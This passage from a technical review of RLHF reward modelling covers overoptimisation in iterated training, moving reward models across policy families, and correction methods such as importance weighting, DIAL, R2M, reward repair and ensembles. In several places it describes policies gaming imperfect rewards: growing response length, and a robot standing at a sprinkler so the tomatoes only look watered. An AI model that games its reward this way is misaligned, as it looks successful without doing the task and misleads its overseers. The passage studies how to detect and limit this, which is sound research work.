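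The project also provides evidence that a labelling budget is better spent on repeated labels for the test set than for the training set, at least for a subjective goal like how engaging a response is. Three annotators judged each pair in one dataset. Nie and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs with unanimous labels and another on one randomly chosen label per pair. On unanimous test pairs, both were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a baseline without this training. On test pairs with a single random label, they scored 59% and 60%, and the baseline scored 59%. Noisy labels were therefore good enough for training but hid most of the improvement in testing.

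### Testing the choices in a simulation

Production projects change too many things at once to show which version of each step works best. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared different versions of the steps in a simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. Each run had four rounds, with 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of PPO per round. Every setting had eight random seeds except one, which had four.

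In the first round, the policy's gold score eventually collapsed, turning negative after the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. When the policy restarted from its fine-tuned checkpoint each round, its gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergences, regardless of which comparisons the reward model had learned from. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed over the rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

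A KL divergence of 200 is not a safe limit for other projects. The KL penalty coefficient in these runs was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by just 0.02 points, and almost nothing except the number of training steps limited how far the policy moved.

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, and using 1,000 drawn equally from every round. Both were much better than a single round, and the mixed sample was slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

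The amount of data explains most of this result. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on every batch had four times as many comparisons as the others. But the developer has already paid for the earlier labels, so reusing them only takes more compute. If each round adds 1,000 comparisons, training on all the data so far in each of the four rounds means processing 10,000 comparisons in total, against 4,000 if each reward model uses only the latest batch.

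A developer could instead keep the old reward models and merge them with the new one. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of merging: averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. At 70 million parameters, merging did not clearly improve on the latest reward model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score had both come close by the fourth round to the results of keeping all the comparisons.

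Merging reward models can leave old errors in place. Suppose the policy has learned a trick that three old reward models score at 2. The latest reward model, whose training comparisons included the trick, scores it at −1. The average is 1.25, so the policy is still rewarded for the trick. Taking the lowest score removes the incentive, but any good response that an old model underrated stays underrated. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons can correct both kinds of error. Averaging worked better for McKinney and colleagues, but their reward models were all trained on the same dataset, so none was out of date.

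For the policy, restarting from the fine-tuned checkpoint was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round took its overoptimisation with it. It got worse again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started each round from a blend of the previous round's first and last weights:

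$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

The policy restarts when $\eta = 0$ and continues when $\eta = 1$. The blend improved steadily and benefited from the larger reward models, but it still performed worse than restarting after four rounds. It also did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

### How far the small models are a guide

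Meta's social chatbot has about 170 times as many parameters as the policy in this simulation. The broad pattern may still hold at that size, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger policies overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. But the value of merging reward models changed when they grew from 70 to 160 million parameters, so the simulation is a poor guide to merging at 70 billion. The simulation's labels also came from a single consistent model, while human labellers disagree, so a real project would need far more than 1,000 comparisons per round.

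The other two recommendations are easier to trust because they match what larger projects did. Anthropic and Meta both kept old comparisons when they retrained their reward models, and both went back to an earlier checkpoint for each new policy. Neither company published a direct test against the alternatives, so their results show that these choices work at scale but don't show whether they are the best ones.

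The simulation's limit of three useful rounds probably doesn't apply to deployed chatbots. The fourteenth version of Meta's social chatbot still produced one of the project's largest gains in live tests. Its users, features and conversations kept changing, so each round of retraining had new data to learn from, whereas the simulation had a fixed judge and a fixed pool of prompts.

The simulation also took all its old comparisons from earlier versions of the same policy, which makes them more useful than comparisons from a different model family would be.

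### When the old comparisons come from other models

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) wanted to improve a language model that their company, SaluteDevices, had fine-tuned. They used this model, the policy, as the starting point for their reward model, but trained the reward model on responses from other models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral. On pairs of the policy's own responses, the reward model agreed with human labellers only 56% of the time.

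The reward model had learned to rely on length. When labellers preferred the shorter of the policy's two responses, it did worse than chance for seven of ten types of task. For summaries, it ranked 71.7% of pairs correctly when the better response was longer and 33.7% when it was shorter. Balancing the training pairs by length had produced a reward model that usually ranked other models' responses correctly when the better one was shorter (59.4% of the time for summaries), but this did not transfer to the new policy's responses.

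PPO with the reward model steadily raised the policy's score, but human comparisons showed improvement on some tasks and decline on others. Kutalev and Markoff then dropped the reward model and tried DPO with three datasets:

| Comparisons | Approximate number | Wins for the trained model against the original | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses from outside the policy | 200,000 | 57 to 43 | Several |
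| A larger collection, filtered for text the policy could plausibly write | 380,000 | 64 to 36 | 2 of 10, slightly |
| The policy's own responses | 11,000 | 64 to 36 | None |

The 11,000 comparisons of the policy's own responses worked as well as a filtered dataset about 35 times as large. They were also cleaner, which may explain part of their value. For each prompt, the researchers chose the two most different of several responses and kept the pair only if three labellers agreed on which was better.

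The filter used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. A perplexity of 5 means that the policy's average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice among five equally likely tokens. For each type of task, Kutalev and Markoff found the perplexity that 95% of the policy's own responses fell below, then kept only pairs in which both responses were under that limit. A developer could filter $\mathcal{D}_0$ this way before retraining a reward model. This would remove text the policy is unlikely to write, but it wouldn't add examples of the policy's own typical mistakes.

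Kutalev and Markoff never retrained the reward model on the policy's own responses, so it's unclear whether that would have made PPO work for them. They considered it too expensive to label a large new dataset every time the fine-tuned model changed. They also tried labelling with GPT-4 and their own 29-billion-parameter model, but these labels matched human choices only about half the time, no better than chance.

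Other groups have automated the labelling. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an open recipe in which a preference model trained on public datasets labels the new responses in each round, because open-source projects usually can't afford repeated human labelling. This preference model wasn't trained on the new policy's responses either, so it needs the same tests as any other transferred reward model. Researchers have also developed ways to update a reward model without new human comparisons, including those in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025).

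## Correcting a reward model with few or no new human labels

Having people label a new policy's responses is the most direct way to correct a reward model, but developers often can't afford to do this, or to repeat it. Researchers have tried cheaper methods that need few or no new human labels. These differ mainly in what the developer must supply, and each leaves some kind of error uncorrected.

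| Method | What the developer needs | What it can't handle |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old comparisons | Probabilities from the policy that wrote the old responses | Kinds of response missing from the old data |
| Aligning features | Old comparisons and unlabelled new responses | Real differences in quality between old and new responses |
| Adding the policy's hidden states | Access to the policy's internals during training | Errors in the reward model's own highest and lowest scores |
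| Relabelling with the old reward model | The old reward model and unlabelled new responses | Errors in the old reward model's labels |
| Repairing specific errors | Some new comparisons | Good responses that the old scorer underrates |
| Learning from demonstrations | Examples of good answers | Responses better than the examples |
| Ensembles | Several reward models | Errors that all of them share |

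### Reweighting the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model with importance weighting, so old comparisons count for more if the new policy is likelier to write their responses. The chance of drawing a particular labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each response, times the chance that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$. Changing the policy changes only the two response probabilities, so everything else cancels from the ratio:

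$$w(x,y_c,y_r) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Multiplying each pair's loss by $w$ makes the expected loss on the old data equal the expected loss on fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses.

The weights can become very large because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy is 1.05 times as likely as the old one to write each token of a 200-token response, it is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, times as likely to write the whole response. If that holds for both responses in a pair, the pair's weight is about 300 million, and a few such pairs can dominate training. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, while its sampling term shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons.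 Offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

The full procedure alternates between the two models:

1. Train a reward model on the old comparisons, then train the policy with it on 100,000 sampled responses.
2. Compute a weight for every old comparison, using the current policy as $\pi_{\text{new}}$.
3. Retrain the reward model with the weighted loss.
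4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, and reset PPO's value model.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In a simulation with a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy learned to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% after one correction of the reward model and 73.6% after two. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 80.5% to 89.6% on the same task, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% as a chatbot. For the Pythia policy, two corrections added about 19% to the training time.

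The weights may have contributed little to this. To limit them, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01. They also put a mixture of the two policies in the denominator, which limits the ratio to 10 before the power is applied. As a result, no pair could count more than about 0.2% extra, although pairs that the new policy was extremely unlikely to write could lose more weight than that.

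An ablation with one run per setting supports the same conclusion. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The new KL reference alone thus gave about two-thirds of the gain, with no change to the reward model. The ablation didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining.

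The method also needs the probability of every old response under the policy that wrote it. A developer who kept the old policy can compute this, but public preference datasets often mix responses from many models, including commercial ones whose weights are private. Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, avoids the problem by using only the new policy's probabilities, but this reweights the data correctly only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response.

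All these experiments corrected for a policy that drifted during training. Switching to a policy from another family would probably produce much more extreme ratios.

### Aligning the features of old and new responses

A developer who doesn't know who wrote the old responses can still sample new ones. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) propose DIAL, which uses these samples without labels. DIAL trains the reward model to represent old and new responses similarly, so that what the model learned from comparisons of the old responses also applies to the new ones.

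The reward model gets a second output layer, called a critic, which tries to tell old responses from new ones by their internal vectors. With $h_\theta$ for the vector and $d_\psi$ for the critic's output, training plays the two against each other:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[d_\psi(h_\theta(x,y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[d_\psi(h_\theta(x,y))\big] - \lambda\,(\text{gradient penalty})$$

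The critic widens the gap between its average outputs for old and new responses, and the network changes its vectors to close the gap. The gradient penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change, so the largest gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of vectors into the other. The Bradley–Terry loss on the old comparisons keeps the network able to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

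Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on Gemma-2B with four kinds of shift. The table shows their average results for each kind, measured by accuracy in the first three rows and by rank correlation with essay grades in the last.

| Shift | Old labels only | DIAL | Trained on labels from the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal text to noisy internet text | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
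| 10 labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL closed the whole gap for translated text, where translation doesn't change the right answer. It closed little of the gap for essays, and two simpler methods did equally well. Grading a whole essay may involve standards that aren't apparent in short arguments. None of the tests involved replacing one policy with another.

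Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new data is at most the error on old data plus a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two datasets, but their proof also assumes that the same true reward function applies to both.

Matching the two distributions could do harm if the new policy is better. Suppose 30% of the old policy's answers are correct and 80% of the new policy's are. If the vectors represent correctness, the critic can use that information to tell the two sets apart. Matching the distributions then requires representing some correct new answers like incorrect old ones, or removing information about correctness from the vectors.

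### Using the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, published in January 2026, describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M gives the reward model the vectors that the policy's last layer computes at each token of a response. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own final vector before the output layer computes the score. At first the score depends entirely on the reward model's own vector, and the policy's contribution grows during training.

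After each policy update, R2M retrains only the attention module and the output layer. It makes training pairs from the reward model's own scores, using the highest-scoring response in each group of responses to a prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. A second loss term spreads out the scores within each group to address low reward variance.

The researchers used a Llama-based reward model to train two policies from different families. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

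| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO with the reward model frozen | 26.0% | 30.2% |
| RLOO, retraining only the output layer | 27.0% | 31.8% |
| RLOO with R2M, added module left untrained | 20.5% | 27.4% |
| RLOO with R2M | 31.2% | 38.2% |

Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the Llama policy's win rate to 26.4%, so R2M depends on the information in them. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy and to 77.4% with the Qwen policy. These gains are surprisingly large for a method that uses no new labels, and the policy's hidden states may contain information about quality that the reward model had not used. But the training prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so the test doesn't show how accurate the reward model would be on unfamiliar material.

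The self-made labels can also reinforce a mistake. If the reward model overrates apologies, the most apologetic response may get the highest score in its group. R2M then treats it as the chosen response and raises its score further.

Neither DIAL nor R2M can detect that people judge a new kind of response differently. Suppose the old policy cited real sources, which labellers liked, and the new policy invents plausible ones. People might not mind the invented citations, or they might strongly prefer an answer with no citations. The old comparisons, the new responses and the policy's hidden states are the same in both cases, so either method would produce the same reward model in both, and it would be wrong in at least one. Reweighting has the same limitation. Only new evidence about what people want can distinguish the two cases.

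### Training a new reward model on the old one's labels

A developer may want a reward model from the new policy's lineage without paying for labels. The old reward model can supply them. It scores two of the new policy's responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the score gap into a probability $q$ that the first is better. The new reward model predicts its own probability $p$ and minimises

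$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when $p = q$. If people would choose the first response 90% of the time but the old reward model predicts 30%, a new reward model that fits its training data perfectly will also predict 30%. The new reward model uses a suitable tokenizer and starting model, which could remove some obstacles to PPO, but the old model's labels add no new information about people's preferences.

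The new reward model can still become more accurate than the old one if it doesn't copy all of the old one's mistakes. This can happen when the mistakes are irregular but the correct pattern is easy to learn from the new starting model's vectors. Researchers call this effect "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to other data. They trained a small reward model on the original labels for half of a preference dataset and used it to relabel the other half. They then trained a larger model from the same family on the new labels. The Llama models had 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models had 1.7 and 8 billion. They compared the two reward models' accuracy on the dataset used for training and on others that neither had seen.

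They also tested a remedy called ANCHOR, which penalises changes in the larger model's vectors relative to a frozen copy of its starting model. The table gives the larger model's lead over the smaller one, in percentage points, for four cases chosen to show the range.

| Family, training dataset → unseen dataset | Plain training: own dataset | Plain training: unseen dataset | ANCHOR: own dataset | ANCHOR: unseen dataset |
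|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | +3.1 | 0.0 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +4.4 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | +1.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 | +8.2 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | −3.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −2.6 |

In the first row, the larger model improved on its teacher by 3.1 points on familiar data but not at all on the unseen dataset. ANCHOR often helped, and it increased training time by about 14% in a representative run. In the last row, though, the larger model trained with ANCHOR was only 0.3 points more accurate than its teacher on familiar data and 2.6 points less accurate on the unseen dataset.

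With plain training, the larger models fell an average of 6.4 points short of their ceiling on unseen datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 points of that gap to the weak labels. The rest remained even with the original labels, because what a reward model learned from one dataset didn't fully apply to another.

Relabelling for a new policy is harder than this experiment in one respect, because the old reward model would label responses from an unfamiliar policy, whereas the small reward model labelled pairs from the dataset it had trained on. The developer should therefore test the new reward model on independently judged pairs, since high agreement with the old one shows only that the copying worked.

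### Repairing specific errors with some new comparisons

Correcting a reward model that is mostly right may take fewer labels than training a replacement. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the original reward and add a learned correction $g$. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, first trains a policy on the current reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an earlier system. The method fits $g$ to all the comparisons so far and trains a policy again on the corrected reward.

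When the old reward ranks a pair wrongly, a correction could raise the score of the better behaviour or lower that of the worse one. The loss favours the second option:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{old}} + g) + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ranked correctly}}\big[g(y_c)^2 + g(y_r)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ranked wrongly}}\big[g(y_c)^2\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary preference loss. The second penalizes any change to the rewards of pairs that the old reward already ranks correctly, and the third penalizes changes to the reward of the preferred behaviour in the other pairs. If a bad behaviour scores 3 and a good one scores 2, the method tends to lower the bad one's score below 2 and leave the good one's score unchanged.

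The researchers tested this on four control problems with simulated preferences. In one, a robot should water every tomato in a small grid, but the faulty reward is also high when it stands at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. Without the last two terms, the correction raised the rewards for whatever the reference policy did. The robot then copied the reference policy, which watered only some of the tomatoes.

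After two rounds of repair, the method outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on three of the problems and matched the best alternative on the fourth, traffic control. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, but it paired every sampled run of one policy with every run of the other, so 361 comparisons required only 38 runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used the repaired rewards to train new policies with different random seeds, and this worked reliably. This is encouraging, given that a frozen reward model misled a new agent in the Atari experiments. Training for longer than in the repair rounds gave equal or better results in traffic control and pandemic planning, but the policy eventually got worse at controlling a diabetic patient's glucose. Changing the random seed is also a milder change than switching language models, because the new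 policy is still of the same kind.

The method can miss good behaviour that the old reward underrates. Once the policy does better than the reference and the reward ranks the two correctly, the loss discourages further changes. The policy may then never try an even better option that the reward still scores too low. The researchers describe a fallback that explores more widely but didn't use it in their experiments.

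The experiments didn't include language models, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related approach to them. The model being trained is itself a generative reward model, and a second model, MetaRM, scores the critiques it writes. Each iteration first updates MetaRM on the part of the data that has human feedback, then uses it to score critiques for the rest. These repeated updates adapt MetaRM to the critiques as they change.

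Another possibility is to put a few new comparisons in the reward model's input and let it infer the new preferences without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, this can't work in general for people with unfamiliar preferences if the comparisons show only which option each person chose. It becomes possible if the comparisons also include how long each person took to decide.

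### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations, or examples of good answers, are a different kind of evidence, and they don't go out of date when the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) turns them into a reward with a method called PARED. A small classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own responses. The reward is $\log D(x,y)$, where $D(x,y)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ is a demonstration. A response with $D = 0.9$ gets −0.1, and one with $D = 0.1$ gets −2.3.

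The discriminator is easy to inspect because it uses only eight features of each response: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. The researchers keep refitting it on recent responses as the policy trains, because differences that were useful at the start may disappear or become exploitable.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. After supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, its answers beat the original model's 79.0% of the time, not counting ties. Further training with PARED gave these results:

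| Discriminator | With length as a feature | Without length |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first fit | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

The frozen discriminator had learned to score longer responses as more likely to be demonstrations. Training against it increased the policy's average response from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, a random demonstration outscored a random policy response only 7.6% of the time. Refitting the discriminator kept responses at about 648 tokens. Removing length from its features worked almost as well, so refitting helped mainly by correcting the discriminator's reliance on length.

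The method did less well with Gemma 3 4B. PARED raised its win rate from 50.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 61.8%, but training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. The gains also depend on a single language model's judgement. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment didn't test imitation of people.

A developer who changes policies can reuse the same demonstrations, because they can train a new discriminator against any policy. But the discriminator rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, so it can't recognise a response that is better than all of them. It also can't detect faults that its features don't capture. For example, an invented citation would affect the reward only if it lowered the helpfulness or harmlessness score. The training signal also weakens as the policy's responses come to resemble the demonstrations.

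### Ensembles as a safeguard

A developer can at least detect unreliable scores by comparing several reward models. Suppose five reward models give a familiar response scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and give an unfamiliar one 3.0, 0.0, 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The unfamiliar response has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average reverses the order, to about −0.06 against 0.94. Training on these adjusted scores pushes the policy less towards responses on which the reward models disagree.

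The safeguard fails when all the reward models make the same mistake. If all five give a padded answer a score of 3, there is no disagreement to penalise. Averaging has a similar limit. If each reward model's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ scores has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five reward models reduce the error to 77% of its original size, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 71%. Varying the starting models and datasets should lower the correlation more than changing only the random seed.

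Published results on language models fit this picture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites several studies in which ensembles improved training. In one of them, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2024), ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

Disagreement can also help a developer decide which responses to label, but it isn't always the best guide. In the reward-repair experiments, one alternative method chose the pairs from the current policy on which an ensemble disagreed most. In the tomato problem, that policy kept heading for the sprinkler, so the reward model learned only about tomatoes along the way. Even with the same loss, the alternative method needed more comparisons than the repair method on three of the four problems. Comparing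 the policy's behaviour with a reference policy's exposed errors that ensemble disagreement had missed.

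## What open post-training recipes do: rebuild the scorer or borrow one

Some developers who publish their post-training recipes build the reward model from their own policy's lineage. Others take one from a different model family and get good results, which seems to conflict with the PPO experiment in which Llama-based reward models barely improved a Tulu policy. The successful recipes differ from that experiment in several ways, so although borrowing can work, we can't tell from them why it does.

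### Scorers from the policy's own lineage

The Allen Institute's Tulu 3 recipe of 2024 is the best-known open example of rebuilding. Its reward model started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the fine-tuned checkpoint from which the final policy also descends, but the recipe made little use of its scores. Programs rewarded the policy for correct mathematics and for following precise instructions, while the reward model supplied the initial weights of PPO's value model. In tests, adding the reward model's scores to these rewards worked less well than using the programs alone.

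Two other developers chose the same kind of starting model in 2024. DeepSeek trained the reward model for DeepSeek-V3 from that model's fine-tuned checkpoints. Alibaba did the same for Qwen2.5-Math, its family of mathematics models, and used solutions that its own models had written.

Even when a scorer and a policy start from the same model, the scorer's quality depends on how it was trained. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained two generative judges from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, then used each judge to train a policy from that same model. One judge had been rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the other also for giving reasons that matched human critiques. After 100 steps of GRPO, the second judge's policy won 52.3% of comparisons against the first judge's policy and lost 39.4%, averaged over four outside judges.

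The judges also differed in best-of-8 sampling on HumanEval+, a coding test. Picking responses with the first judge lowered the policy's score from 77.1% to 75.0%, while picking with the second raised it to 86.0%.

### Nemotron 3 Nano's borrowed judge

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a case of borrowing across model families. The policy is a language model that NVIDIA pretrained itself, with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active per token. The judge started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

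The judge reads a conversation and two possible responses, then reasons about the responses' strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, plus synthetic safety data. The judge's own reward was

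$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1} - G_{h1}| - |P_{h2} - G_{h2}| - |P_r - G_r|$$

where $P$ marks the judge's numbers, $G$ marks the correct ones, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format. If the correct scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, a judge that writes 3, 2 and 3 gets −2. NVIDIA included each pair in both orders to discourage the judge from favouring a position.

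The trained judge then supplied the reward for the policy in four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. Comparing all of them would take 120 pairs, so NVIDIA arranges them in a ring and compares each response only with its two neighbours. That makes 16 comparisons. The judge reads each response first in one of its comparisons and second in the other, which offsets any preference for a position.
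2. If two responses get the same helpfulness score, the ranking $s_r$ breaks the tie. The first response gains $3.5 - s_r$ points and the second gains $s_r - 3.5$.
3. Each response's base reward is the average of its scores from the two comparisons.
4. A length adjustment favours shorter responses, and GRPO compares the resulting rewards within the group.

The table shows an example with four responses compared in a ring. A beat B 4 to 3, D beat C 4 to 2, and A beat D 5 to 4. B and C tied at 3, but the judge gave a ranking of 2 in B's favour, which changed B's score to 4.5 and C's to 1.5. For simplicity, the adjustment covers only the length of the reasoning.

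| Response | Scores | Base reward | Reasoning tokens | Length adjustment | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 5 | 4.50 | 1,200 | −0.28 | 4.22 |
| B | 3 and 4.5 | 3.75 | 400 | +0.22 | 3.97 |
| C | 1.5 and 2 | 1.75 | 800 | −0.03 | 1.72 |
| D | 4 and 4 | 4.00 | 600 | +0.09 | 4.09 |

The tie-breaker can leave a tied pair further apart than a pair with scores of 4 and 3. Rankings are whole numbers, so a tie always becomes a gap of at least one point, and a ranking of 1 makes it a gap of five.

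### What the length controls do

NVIDIA added the length adjustment because responses grew quickly during training. Most of the growth was in the reasoning trace, which isn't included in the judge's input. A longer trace may slightly improve the answer, and the base reward doesn't penalize its length.

For a response with a trace of $\ell_i$ tokens, the adjustment starts from

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

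where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest traces in the group. The shortest trace gets 1 and the longest gets 0. The code subtracts the group's average from these values and multiplies the result by 0.5. It then does the same for the length of the final answer.

Comparing lengths only within a group avoids penalizing the policy when a hard prompt makes every response long. But the adjustment also applies when the lengths are nearly equal. If they range from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the shortest response still gains half a point over the longest.

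The response with the shortest trace gets a further bonus of 0.5, as does the one with the shortest answer, but each bonus requires a base reward at or above the group's 80th percentile. In the example, B has the shortest trace but misses the bonus because its base reward is too low. On a five-point scale, a response that earns both bonuses can gain two points relative to one with the longest trace and the longest answer. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

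### Later versions of the same approach

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) post-trained the same pretrained Nemotron model differently. They again used a judge based on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, with the same length controls, but compared all 120 pairs of responses, so each response took part in 15 comparisons instead of two. This requires 7.5 times as many comparisons as the ring, but if the judge's errors were independent, averaging would reduce the error to 26% of that in a single comparison, against 71% with the ring.

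Their main RLHF stage lasted about 30 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.03. In another experiment, they measured progress on Arena-Hard v2, a test in which a judge model compares answers to difficult prompts:

| Training method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF with the Qwen-based judge | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF with the Qwen-based judge | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
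| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Gains of about 10 and 30 points are good evidence that a judge from another model family can train a policy. Distillation did at least as well in fewer steps. The policy writes responses, a teacher model gives feedback on every token, and training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the policy does. But one of the three teachers had already been trained with RLHF, so the 52 distillation steps leave out part of the training involved.

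Distillation could also reduce how often a developer needs a borrowed scorer. The developer could train one checkpoint with the scorer, then use that checkpoint to teach others in the same lineage. Yang and colleagues point out that teachers derived from the policy's own fine-tuned checkpoint share its tokenizer and reduce distribution shift.

NVIDIA kept the Qwen starting model for its judge when it trained a larger, 120-billion-parameter policy. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a judge that also follows written principles, which let NVIDIA guide the policy's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. This judge provided rewards throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and in a final stage devoted to RLHF.

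*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaces the ring with a fixed opponent. The judge, a new variant of the one for Nemotron 3 Ultra, compares every response with the same answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B-it. It scores each response on several criteria, and the reward is the average. A response therefore can't benefit from weak neighbours. But once nearly every response beats the Gemma answer, the comparisons may be less useful for identifying which response is best.

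### A Llama-based reward model for Qwen policies

An ordinary reward model can also improve a policy from another family. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They ran GRPO for 400 steps with eight responses per prompt.

They didn't use the raw scores. For each prompt they had a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward was

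$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted chance that people would prefer the response to the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, a lead of two points gets 0.88, and a lead of four gets 0.98. The order of the responses stays the same, but raising an already high score adds little to the policy's reward.

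This shaping didn't stop the policy from writing longer and longer answers. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a version that divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

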